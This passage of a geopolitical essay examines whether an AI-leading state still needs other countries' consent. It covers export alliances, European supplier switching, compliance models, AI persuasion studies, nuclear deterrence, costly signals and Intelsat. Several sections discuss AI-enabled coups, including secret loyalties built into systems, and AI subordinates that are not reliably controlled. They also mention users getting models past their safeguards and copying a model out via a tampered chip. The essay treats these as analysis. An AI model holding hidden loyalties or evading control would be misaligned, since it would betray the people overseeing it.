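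Because membership requires so little, it is weak evidence of support. The next step was a little more demanding. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which describes the technologies and infrastructure they agree to protect. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) gives the text, along with the State Department's comment that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

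No EU government signed that day. They objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to Europe's freedom to make its own rules, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). A footnote in the published text explains that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, which was an easy concession. The other two objections are harder to meet, because a vague list of sensitive technologies lets the strongest member fill in the details later. Even so, the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to sign within days, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*. The declaration commits no money and doesn't divide up production, so a late signature would be weak evidence that they will later turn down Chinese business at Washington's request.

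An AI leader needs foreign customers, whose purchases help pay for the next generation of models. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, addresses this need by promoting "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, mostly from American companies. A customer that has built its public services on American systems will find it expensive to leave.

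A government may like an American AI package but hesitate to rely on it if Washington might withdraw the model next year, so it will want some assurance before it signs. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, notes that the program exists alongside the administration's "somewhat erratic" export controls, which have recently extended from chips to AI models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, which has bought heavily into American AI. He said that trusted partners should help design such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The same article quotes an EU official who said European legislation was not up for negotiation.

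### Europe's search for other suppliers

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him, Europeans could see that American sanctions might reach an official in The Hague through his email account. In June a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French permission.

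Plans to leave American suppliers followed quickly. In October 2025 the court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German package of open-source programs. At a Franco-German summit the next month, companies promised more than €12 billion for European digital technology. In January 2026 the French government announced that its civil servants would switch from Teams and Zoom to a French video service by 2027.

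Actual switching has been much smaller. The best example is the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025. But it had decided to move before the sanctions on Khan, largely to save money and control its own data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud market in mid-2025, and European providers had about 15 percent, according to Synergy Research Group. Those figures are too early to show any effect of Khan's case, but the European share had barely changed since 2022, despite earlier projects such as Gaia-X, which France and Germany started to give Europe its own trusted cloud.

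American companies have also adapted. In January 2026 Amazon opened a "European Sovereign Cloud" in Germany, with European staff and separate systems. Customers get more protection without having to rebuild their software, although Amazon remains an American company. As Singh and Sengupta point out, keeping data in a country doesn't stop a foreign firm from managing it.

Europe's best-known AI developer is the French company Mistral. ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder. Mistral gives European governments an alternative to American models, but it relies on Nvidia's chips, so a government that switches to it still depends on the United States for hardware.

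These choices are a better measure of reliability than of legitimacy. A city council might accept American leadership in NATO and still want an email provider that no American president can order to close an account. Another might detest American policy and keep Microsoft because retraining everyone is too expensive. Suspicion of big technology firms is also not peculiar to Europe. Bômont (2025), in *Reining in the US 'tech-industrial complex'*, notes that Democrats, particularly the Biden administration, also tried to restrain them with competition law. Khan's case damaged the belief that an American supplier would keep serving its customers during a political quarrel. Washington would need buyers to hold that belief in order to sell AI systems that whole governments run on.

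### Dependence in both directions

Other states also depend on the leader. Most countries can't build a frontier model, and nearly all of them buy their AI chips from American designers. If South Korea withheld memory, the United States could withhold the finished chips that contain it. An AI leader might therefore get what it needs by trading access to its systems, even if no other state accepted its right to lead.

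The leader's threat would probably take effect sooner. A company can close a foreign customer's account in a day. If ASML stopped delivering new machines, chipmakers would keep using their old ones, and a chip shortage would develop slowly. Refusing to service existing machines would do damage earlier, since they need spare parts and ASML's engineers. But either step would ruin ASML's own business, and no Dutch government has proposed either. Suppliers are more likely to apply controls slowly or ask for a higher price.

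The leader's threat is also weaker when its customers have alternatives. They can already download capable Chinese models and run them on their own computers, so for now Washington can deny them the best systems but not AI altogether. Losing the best systems would be more serious if the lead were wider, as in the earlier example of a hegemon whose clients had no other supplier.

AI could also help the leader replace its suppliers. An invented example shows how much this might matter. Suppose that a refusal hurts the leader only after its stocks run out, so that the number of years it goes without an input is

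R − B

where R is the time it takes to replace the input and B is how long existing stocks and machines last. If R is smaller than B, the leader never goes without. Let B be 2 years for both a mineral, with an R of 3, and a lithography machine, with an R of 12. The leader would go without new minerals for 1 year and without new machines for 10.

If half the replacement time in each case is design and research, and AI does all of it instantly, R falls to 1.5 years for the mineral and 6 for the machine. The mineral supplier then has no leverage, but a refusal by the machine maker would still delay the leader by 4 years. AI would thus free the leader first from the suppliers that are easier to replace and leave it relying on a few that are very hard to replace.

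The remaining half is building and testing, which includes pouring concrete, getting permits, installing equipment and finding out why a new process ruins most of its wafers. Good robots and simulations could shorten this work too, but nobody knows by how much. Even 4 years could be a long time if AI keeps improving at its 2026 pace, because a leader that couldn't add new chips might lose its lead before it had replaced the machines that make them.

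Suppliers can also anticipate losing their leverage. If ASML or the Dutch government expected AI to make ASML's machines replaceable within a few years, it would have reason to bargain hard now, while withholding them would still hurt the leader. A leader that wanted to avoid this would do better to offer good terms early, or at least not to announce that it expects to manage without its suppliers soon.

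## Whether AI could replace willing followers

Once a power that leads in AI has enough chips, its machines might do much of the work that dominant powers have needed other people to do. Refusing to help that power might then achieve very little.

This argument started with rulers and their own citizens. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, 190 lawmakers got in and voted against the decree, and Yoon gave up about six hours after declaring it. His plan needed thousands of people to carry it out, and too few were willing.

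Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect advanced AI to let a handful of people do what used to require the cooperation of an army. Their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. An executive at an AI company could build a secret loyalty to himself into systems that an army later buys. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else.

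*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a scenario without a coup. States have needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, and this need may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive. The paper cites Levi's work on taxpayers who mostly pay willingly. It also cites "rentier states", which are funded by oil income and similar rents and can listen less to people they hardly tax. If AI produced most of the wealth and staffed the police, every government would be in roughly the position of a rentier state. Nobody would have to plan this, because each government would adopt AI for fear of falling behind the others.

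*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a large assumption to make about a leading state whose AI still depends on foreign suppliers and officials. Some of the people losing power would be those suppliers and officials, and they could interrupt the AI's progress.

### From citizens to other states

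A dominant power has never depended on other states as completely as a king depends on his soldiers and taxpayers. American forces did most of the fighting in Kuwait and Iraq. The United States mainly lacked territory in the right place, such as a road through Turkey into northern Iraq. Uncrewed tanks would still have needed that road. AI might help design drones that fly from ships or American soil, which would reduce the need for foreign bases, but heavy equipment still has to land somewhere.

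Allied troops and money are easier to replace. Machines could replace a few thousand infantry, and the billions that Japan and Germany paid in 1991 would matter less to a country that AI had made much richer.

In Kuwait, a rentier state, oil money freed the monarchy from relying on taxpayers but left it dependent on foreign buyers and protectors, as Iraq's invasion showed in 1990. A state that led in AI and lived on selling AI services abroad might likewise depend less on its own voters and more on its foreign customers.

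Other states can resist a dominant power better than its citizens can. They have armies and borders, some have their own AI, and many can turn to a rival power. But they never had one protection that citizens are about to lose. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits soldiers from. Foreigners seldom have relatives in the leader's army, so they already relied on other protections, and replacing soldiers with AI changes less for them in this respect.

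### The compliance model with cheap monitoring

In the earlier model of compliance, the leader spent 100p on watching each state, where p is the chance of catching and punishing a defection. Suppose AI cuts this to 5p, because it can read the shipping records, satellite images and intercepted messages that used to occupy thousands of analysts. The other numbers stay the same. A state loses 10 by complying, the penalty for defecting is 20, and there are 50 states.

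| How states regard the leader | Chance of punishment needed (p) | Watching 50 states at 100p | Watching 50 states at 5p |
|---|---|---|---|
| They feel an obligation worth 6 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 50 |
| They feel no obligation | 0.5 | 2,500 | 125 |
| They resent it, which counts as −5 | 0.75 | 3,750 | 187.5 |

Legitimacy now saves the leader 75 a year, down from 1,500. It still cuts the bill by 60 percent, but the bill is now so small that the saving isn't worth much effort. If winning the obligation costs 6,000, as in the earlier example, the leader needs 80 years to recover the money instead of four.

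Resentment also matters less to the leader, because it now adds only 62.5 to the leader's costs, down from 1,250. But if resentment reaches −10, the leader has to catch every defection, and beyond that point states defect even when they are certain of punishment. A leader that has got used to unpopularity having almost no effect might not notice that it is close to this limit.

Contagious refusals would also matter much less. In the earlier example, the ninth state to refuse weakened everyone else's sense of obligation and doubled the bill from 1,250 to 2,500. At the new price, the bill would rise only from 62.5 to 125, so a small state that threatened to set a bad example could no longer ask for much in return for its loyalty.

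### What cheap monitoring can't compel

The rerun assumes that AI makes surveillance cheaper but no more effective. If even the best surveillance catches a lazy customs search only 30 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, the leader still needs officers who feel some obligation, however little the surveillance costs. If AI raised the detection rate to 50 percent, the leader could do without that obligation. So it matters greatly whether AI can detect lapses that people couldn't detect at any price.

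AI can often replace willing followers when a government is watching its own citizens, because the government can put cameras on its own streets and require companies to hand over their records. But the United States can't put cameras in a Malaysian customs shed unless Malaysia agrees or American spies install them secretly. The first option still requires Malaysia's consent, and the second, if discovered, can cause the kind of trouble Washington had with Brazil after the Snowden leaks. Smugglers will also have AI, and can use it to forge convincing paperwork.

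Monitoring doesn't help against a state that refuses openly. Turkey kept out American ground troops, Spain closed its bases, and Denmark would not sell Greenland, and Washington knew about each refusal because none was hidden. In the model, a penalty of 20 can't make a state accept a loss of 30, even if detection is certain (p = 1). Most of the refusals that hindered the United States in its wars were open, so perfect surveillance would have made little difference to them.

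Some help is also hard to judge after the event. An allied intelligence officer with a hunch about a planned attack can keep it to himself, and an ally that sees a flaw in an American war plan can stay quiet. The dominant power cannot punish them for withholding ideas it doesn't know they had. It could use AI to produce such ideas itself, and AI is better suited to that than to detecting who withheld them. But an AI trained largely on what the dominant power already knows may not know what a Jordanian officer has heard from his cousins.

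An endorsement loses part of its value when it is forced. If everyone knows that the leader forced a government to vote for a war, others may still infer from the vote that this government won't obstruct the war, but the vote won't persuade any doubtful voter that the war is right.

The discussion so far concerns p, the chance of getting caught. A leader could also use AI to change the other terms, by persuading foreigners that it deserves to lead or by becoming so strong that nobody could survive its penalties.

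### Persuasion by machine

There is now good evidence that AI can change people's minds in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people were on the receiving end. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, argued about it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something harmless:

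| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

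The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

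But the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those they reached, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

A leader that wanted foreigners to accept its rule would therefore have to keep talking to them, and nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. A leader could afford to pay people to take part. The participants earned about £12 an hour, and at that rate 14 minutes with each of Germany's roughly 70 million adults would cost about £200 million. The German government would presumably object, but a leader whose companies already ran the chatbots that Germans use every day could hold the conversations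 more discreetly.

The experiments also differ from the case that matters here. People's views on a domestic policy proposal are easier to change than their views on whether the United States may station troops in their town. Each participant heard only one side, whereas China could also try to persuade the Germans whom the United States was trying to win over. And ministers, who decide what help to give, have advisers and interests that online volunteers lack. Goldsmith and Horiuchi found that foreign opinion mattered for troops and hardly at all for UN votes, so persuading the public would probably help most on the issues where persuasion is hardest.

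If it worked anyway, the result would count as legitimacy under Hurd's definition, which doesn't depend on how people came to hold a belief. The hegemons Ikenberry and Kupchan studied also shaped foreign beliefs, through schools, occupation and aid. A definition that excluded every belief a powerful state had encouraged would leave very little legitimacy anywhere.

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a stricter standard in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He thought that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power being justified. A population that hears about the world mostly from one state's AI systems is in a similar position, though persuasion isn't quite coercion. One possible test is whether people would keep the belief after learning how they got it. A German who found that a chatbot had persuaded her with invented facts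 would probably feel deceived in the way Finnemore describes, and might end up more hostile than before.

For restraint, though, where the belief comes from matters more than what it is called. In Finnemore's account, legitimacy limits a unipole because other people decide whether to grant it and can ask for something first. If the unipole could produce the belief at will, its need for legitimacy would no longer restrain it.

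### Nuclear retaliation

The leader could instead try to become so strong that refusal is hopeless. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the expectation that AI will make this possible the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters think that once AI can do AI research, even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. They expect the leader to then use its AI to invent weapons and defences that could disarm any opponent quickly and at little risk, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs.

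The comparison with Hernán Cortés supports the doctrine less than it seems to, because he is one of history's clearer examples of a technological leader who needed willing followers. He besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule. His steel and horses also mattered, and smallpox had already killed much of the population.

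Opponents with nuclear weapons are an even harder problem. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, they noted that nuclear-armed states have rarely been able to impose their wishes on one another. This holds as long as each side keeps a "second-strike capability", meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to hit back. According to the podcast's summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, even 5 percent of an arsenal is enough. For China, which had about 600 warheads in early 2025, that would be 30.

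A rough calculation shows how reliable the attacker's AI would have to be. Suppose the target has 300 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is about 5 percent (0.99^300). Even at 99.9 percent per launcher, at least one would survive about a quarter of the time. In practice the failures would probably cluster, because a decoy that fools the AI once is likely to fool it again. Clustering would make a perfect strike more likely than these figures, but it would also make it more likely that dozens of launchers survive.

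The attacker can't know beforehand whether a first strike would succeed. As Winter-Levy and Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview, nobody can test one on the real target. A president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an AI's assurance that it had found every target.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes the danger more seriously, arguing that AI could help locate mobile missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could disable an enemy's command systems before it could respond. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that a wide enough gap might one day allow a disarming strike that is nearly impossible today. But the defender can use AI too. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) discusses the work of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher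 who thinks AI may be at least as useful for deception as for detection. Cheap decoys and false signals could keep an attacker uncertain.

Which side of this dispute is right depends on how far the defender lags behind the attacker. Hiding probably stays easier than finding if the lag is a few months, but if it is ten years, the defender's decoys may look as crude to the attacker as wooden aircraft would to a modern satellite. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that a forthcoming paper by Coates works through the technical conditions and concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to yield a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* itself says only that it isn't at all clear that such an advantage is possible. This more cautious claim seems about right, given that the weapons in question don't exist.

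The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 offers some evidence from an actual military lead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani credit ethical, political and normative constraints for the United States not using it to conquer the world. The United States may also have lacked the means, since it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and faced a very large Soviet army. The monopoly didn't even stop Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948, which suggests a weapon too terrible to use gives its owner less control than one might expect.

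Nuclear deterrence protects only the nine states that have nuclear weapons and the allies they are prepared to defend. Spain, Brazil and Malaysia have no such weapons, and America's allies rely on an American arsenal that can't protect them from the United States. Deterrence may still help these countries by keeping China and Russia independent, so that they have somewhere else to turn. In the earlier example of extraction, a leader could take 90 a year from a weaker state that had no alternative, but only 25 or 60 from one that did. Winter-Levy also told Rodriguez that deterrence doesn't end coercion. A leader that dared not attack a nuclear-armed state could still cut off a country's access to AI.

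### Machines as subordinates

This section has so far assumed that AI systems do what the leader wants. Kulveit and colleagues explain why a government would expect this. Unlike human officials, AI systems would not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, but this holds only if they are "successfully controlled".

That condition would be hard to meet. Kulveit and colleagues themselves doubt that people could closely oversee AI workers, which would do too much, too fast. Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" go further, expecting someone to build superintelligent AI before anyone knows how to control it. A government at war might still rely on such systems.

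Human subordinates disobey too, as the Chinese emperors' tax collectors did. But individuals disobey for different reasons and at different times, so a ruler can usually play one off against another. A hundred thousand copies of the same model share the same faults, so they may all obey for years and then make the same mistake on the same day. The leader also has to worry about the secret loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors describe, since a system that never refuses an order may secretly serve someone else.

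An unreliable monitor needn't rebel to cause trouble. Suppose it wrongly accuses a tenth of the states that comply, and the leader punishes them. Complying now protects a state less than it did, because it may suffer the penalty anyway. What holds a state in line is the difference between the two risks, so a state that feels no obligation complies only if

(p − q) × F ≥ c

where q is the chance of a false accusation, F is the penalty of 20 and c is the cost of 10. With q at 0.1, p has to rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Watching 50 states costs 150 instead of 125, which is trivial, but the leader now punishes five loyal states in every round. Those states have every reason to stop feeling loyal, and the others can see what loyalty is worth.

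The leader can have people check the accusations. This makes AI monitoring more expensive, but it restores some of the value of legitimacy only if the amount of checking grows with the amount of monitoring. If checks raise the cost of monitoring from 5p to 15p, legitimacy saves 225 a year, up from 75 but still far below 1,500. If the checks cost a fixed 500, the saving stays at 75. The unreliability of AI agents is therefore a strong reason not to hand an empire over to them, but a weaker reason to seek consent.

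### What unwilling subjects produce

People who accept a government tend to work harder, invest more and hide less, so a leader who rules by force finds less to take. That loss may not be enough to deter a leader. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman examined occupied industrial countries, including France under Nazi rule, and found that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal from them.

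Suppose a willing partner's economy produces 100 a year, and the leader gains 10 of that through trade. If the leader uses force instead, the partner's economy shrinks to 60, but the leader takes 40 percent of it, which is 24. The leader's income rises even though the two countries' combined income falls. If the willing economy grows at 3 percent a year and the coerced one doesn't grow, the leader's annual income from willing trade takes about 30 years to catch up, which is longer than most governments plan ahead.

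AI would strengthen the case for force if it did most of the work. An economy run largely by machines might shrink only to 90 when its people stopped cooperating, because the machines would keep working. Forty percent of that is 36, and the returns from consent would take about 43 years to catch up. The people would have lost their power to make exploitation unprofitable, as Kulveit and colleagues fear citizens will lose such power at home.

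The same wealth could also make exploitation less tempting. A leader whose machines had multiplied its income many times over might not care about an extra 26 from a neighbour. But it would still want things that AI can't easily make more of, such as land, minerals and obedience for its own sake, and it might be most inclined to demand those.

### Refusal at home

The government of a country that leads in AI also needs its own people to carry out its orders. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and the company let the contract lapse. As long as AI systems need engineers to build them and officers to approve their targets, those people can refuse. But Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to make this kind of refusal irrelevant, and it is already taking over the work of engineers, including Google's. AI developers could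 train their systems to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some form of the check that conscientious soldiers provide, but a government that controlled the training could remove it.

Voters may protect foreigners less well than they protect themselves. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Chow and Levin's experiments suggest that voters dislike their government's hypocrisy when somebody points it out, but nobody has tested whether they would dislike it in a war in which they lost neither lives nor money.

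American institutions have still sometimes protected other countries. The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, to the relief of exporters around the world. The companies that sued were American importers, and they did so because they were paying the tariffs.

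## Whether a rising AI leader would bind itself

Other countries can't count on American importers to go to court whenever the US government mistreats foreigners. They would rather have a binding promise from the AI leader. The best time to demand one is while the leader still needs their machines, chips and customs officers. But a leader that expects to depend less on other countries each year has a good reason to make the promise now and break it later.

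Ikenberry's victor is in the opposite position, because it shares power in the expectation of decline. Suppose again that there are 100 disputes now and 100 later, but that this time the leader's AI is far ahead in the later period:

| | Leader wins now | Leader wins once its AI is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Without agreed rules | 60 | 90 |
| With agreed rules | 75 | 70 |

A rising leader that binds itself wins 15 more disputes now, because followers who trust it help it more, but gives up 20 later. The declining leader did the reverse, giving up influence early to have more later. When the rising leader is due to give up those 20 disputes, it can break the rules and win 90 after all, and nobody will be strong enough to stop it. Followers who expect this will help less from the start.

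### Promises to a rival

A rival that expects the United States to become overwhelmingly powerful might attack it while an attack could still work. Patell and Guest propose that the United States make such a preventive attack less likely through restraint, by which they mean a decision not to threaten an adversary's survival even if AI made that easy. This is much narrower than Ikenberry's strategic restraint. A leader could exercise this restraint and still pressure its allies for money, so it would not by itself win their consent.

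Two problems make the promise hard to believe. Patell and Guest call one the power shift. A fine of $100 billion might restrain a government today but mean little to a country that AI had made many times richer, and a bad reputation does less harm once a state no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The other is the type shift, a change in what the government wants. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more aggressive when domination starts to look possible.

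Talk is cheap, so a state that wants others to believe its promise has to put something at stake. Patell and Guest use a list of four costly signals from the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Signal | When the state pays | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | A large research programme to make AI models respect sovereignty |
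| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The yearly bill for keeping that research going |
| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund if it keeps its word | AI chips placed in a foreign country that can seize them |

In their formal model, a future leader chooses a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c. If the rival holds off, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive leader that uses it gains V_D, minus any penalty m for breaking its promise, and the rival loses V_B. If the leader keeps its promise, both sides get zero. An aggressive leader therefore keeps its promise only if

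V_D ≤ m

Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 100 and the penalty for breaking its promise not to dominate is 30. It would still gain 70 by breaking the promise, so the promise wouldn't restrain it. The same penalty might have been enough a few years earlier, when rivals could fight back and an attempt at domination was worth only 20.

Sunk and instalment costs don't help. A government that has already spent 30 on research ends up with 70 if it dominates its rival and −30 if it doesn't, and that difference of 100 stays the same however much it has spent. An aggressive government would also pay for the signal at least as willingly as a peaceful one, because it has more to gain from getting through the dangerous period without being attacked.

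Tying hands and reducible costs can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. The rival then doesn't need to know whether the leader is aggressive, because even an aggressive leader would lose by breaking its word. The promise would also reveal the leader's intentions in one special case, where an aggressive government would be so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it can't use. Only a peaceful government would then make the promise, but the penalty would have to be at least V_D + c, which is 140 if war costs 40.

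### How afraid a rival has to be

All this assumes the rival is certain that the leader will get the advantage. Patell and Guest think real rivals would be much less sure, and might doubt that AI can produce such an advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy them.

Suppose that a rival thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a decisive advantage is possible. If it is, the rival puts the chance that Washington gains it at 0.5, and the chance that Washington then uses it to end the rival's independence at 0.4. The probability of the outcome it fears is

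0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1

In the appendix, a rival holds off as long as this probability, p, satisfies

p ≤ c / V_B

If the rival puts the harm from war at 40 and the harm from losing its independence at 200, the limit is 0.2, so it doesn't attack. A more frightened rival that puts the second harm at 800 has a limit of 0.05. It would attack, but Washington could prevent this by persuading it that the chance of aggression was 0.2 instead of 0.4. This modest change in belief wouldn't have to come from a single measure. Patell and Guest suggest combining several, such as regular diplomacy, officials with a record of respecting sovereignty, and a larger role for Congress in decisions to use force. The promise might not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

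Patell and Guest use this limit to analyse the type shift, where p is the chance that a peaceful government turns aggressive. But p matters only if the penalty for breaking the promise is too small, because a penalty that outweighs the value of domination restrains an aggressive successor too.

The model also rests on the assumption that an attack would work. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the American project, the more frightened rival's limit would double to 0.1. The harm to the attacker also varies widely with the kind of attack. A nuclear war could harm a country nearly as much as losing its independence, so hardly any level of fear would justify starting one. Secretly sabotaging a data centre might do the attacker very little harm unless the United States retaliated. This variation may partly explain why experts disagree about the danger. Patell and Guest place Dan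 Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range, and Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end.

The rival's doubts will not last if AI keeps improving. Once the rival is sure that the advantage is possible and that Washington will get it, p rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the frightened rival with a limit of 0.05 needs far more reassurance. Some reassurance could also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-designed weapons might convince an adversary that such weapons are close.

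### Guarantees built into machines

A leader could also try to make itself unable to dominate other countries, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it could build AI systems that refuse any order to help conquer another country, or missiles that disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace. A rival that fully believed in such a guarantee would not need to fear domination, whoever won the next American election.

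Nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, though, and users regularly get current models to do things their developers tried to prevent. The rival would also have to be sure that no other system existed in a secret data centre. Even a model that refused to plan a war might do research that led to a new weapon, or help build a successor that would not refuse.

One possible safeguard is an AI chip with a sealed processor that controls or reports how people use the chip. In *Part III* of a report on such chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask how countries that distrust each other could rely on them. The countries could design the processor together, or each bloc could make its own and the chip would work only if both agreed. Inspectors would watch the factories, and a registry would track the chips.

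Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in every thousand. A state that tampered with 1,000 devices would have a 63 percent chance of getting caught, which might deter it from secretly training a large model, since that takes many chips. But copying an existing model out of the system might require tampering with only one device, and the tests would have only a 0.1 percent chance of catching that. The technology may also take several years to develop, and by then the leader could be less willing to install it.

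Keeping the leader's chips abroad is technically simpler. The leader could still use them over the internet, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked anyone. Patell and Guest concede that a leader with powerful AI might take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time. They also say the United States seems very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

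### How votes in Intelsat changed

Votes and shares could give other countries some control before the leader gets too strong. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar look for a precedent in Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964. COMSAT, a private company created under an act of Congress, ran the system at first.

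The United States was far enough ahead in technology to build the satellites alone. But it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which it could not win by imposing a system on other countries. It also needed those countries to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory.

| Period | American share of votes | What Washington could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 60.1 percent | Decide most matters alone, but 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent |
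| 1964 to 1973, as members joined | Falling, but never below 50.5 percent | Block any decision |
| From 1973 | At most 40 percent | Decide nothing alone |

Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 percent of the votes. On some important decisions, including budgets and contracts, their support was enough for the United States to get its way if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

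Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which at first meant its international telephone traffic. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), likewise based each member's investment on its use of the satellites. As other countries used them more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the mid-1980s. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and in 2001 its members privatised it. By then the United States had no Soviet rival, and fibre-optic cables had taken much of Intelsat's business.

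The Americans accepted this loss of control because they expected their technological lead to shrink. They wanted to make the important early choices, such as what kind of satellite to use, and they tried to prolong the interim terms that favoured them. The Europeans accepted those terms in return for a promise to renegotiate later, when they expected to be stronger. Intelsat therefore fits Ikenberry's account of a leader that binds itself before it declines. Forethought acknowledges that Washington may be less willing to make this trade if AI increases its dominance.

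Votes in Intelsat also gave the Europeans no control over American rockets. In 1974 the United States launched Symphonie, a French-German communications satellite, but only on condition that its owners didn't use it commercially. The dispute helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

### Whose consent an AI project would obtain

MacAskill proposed a version for AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

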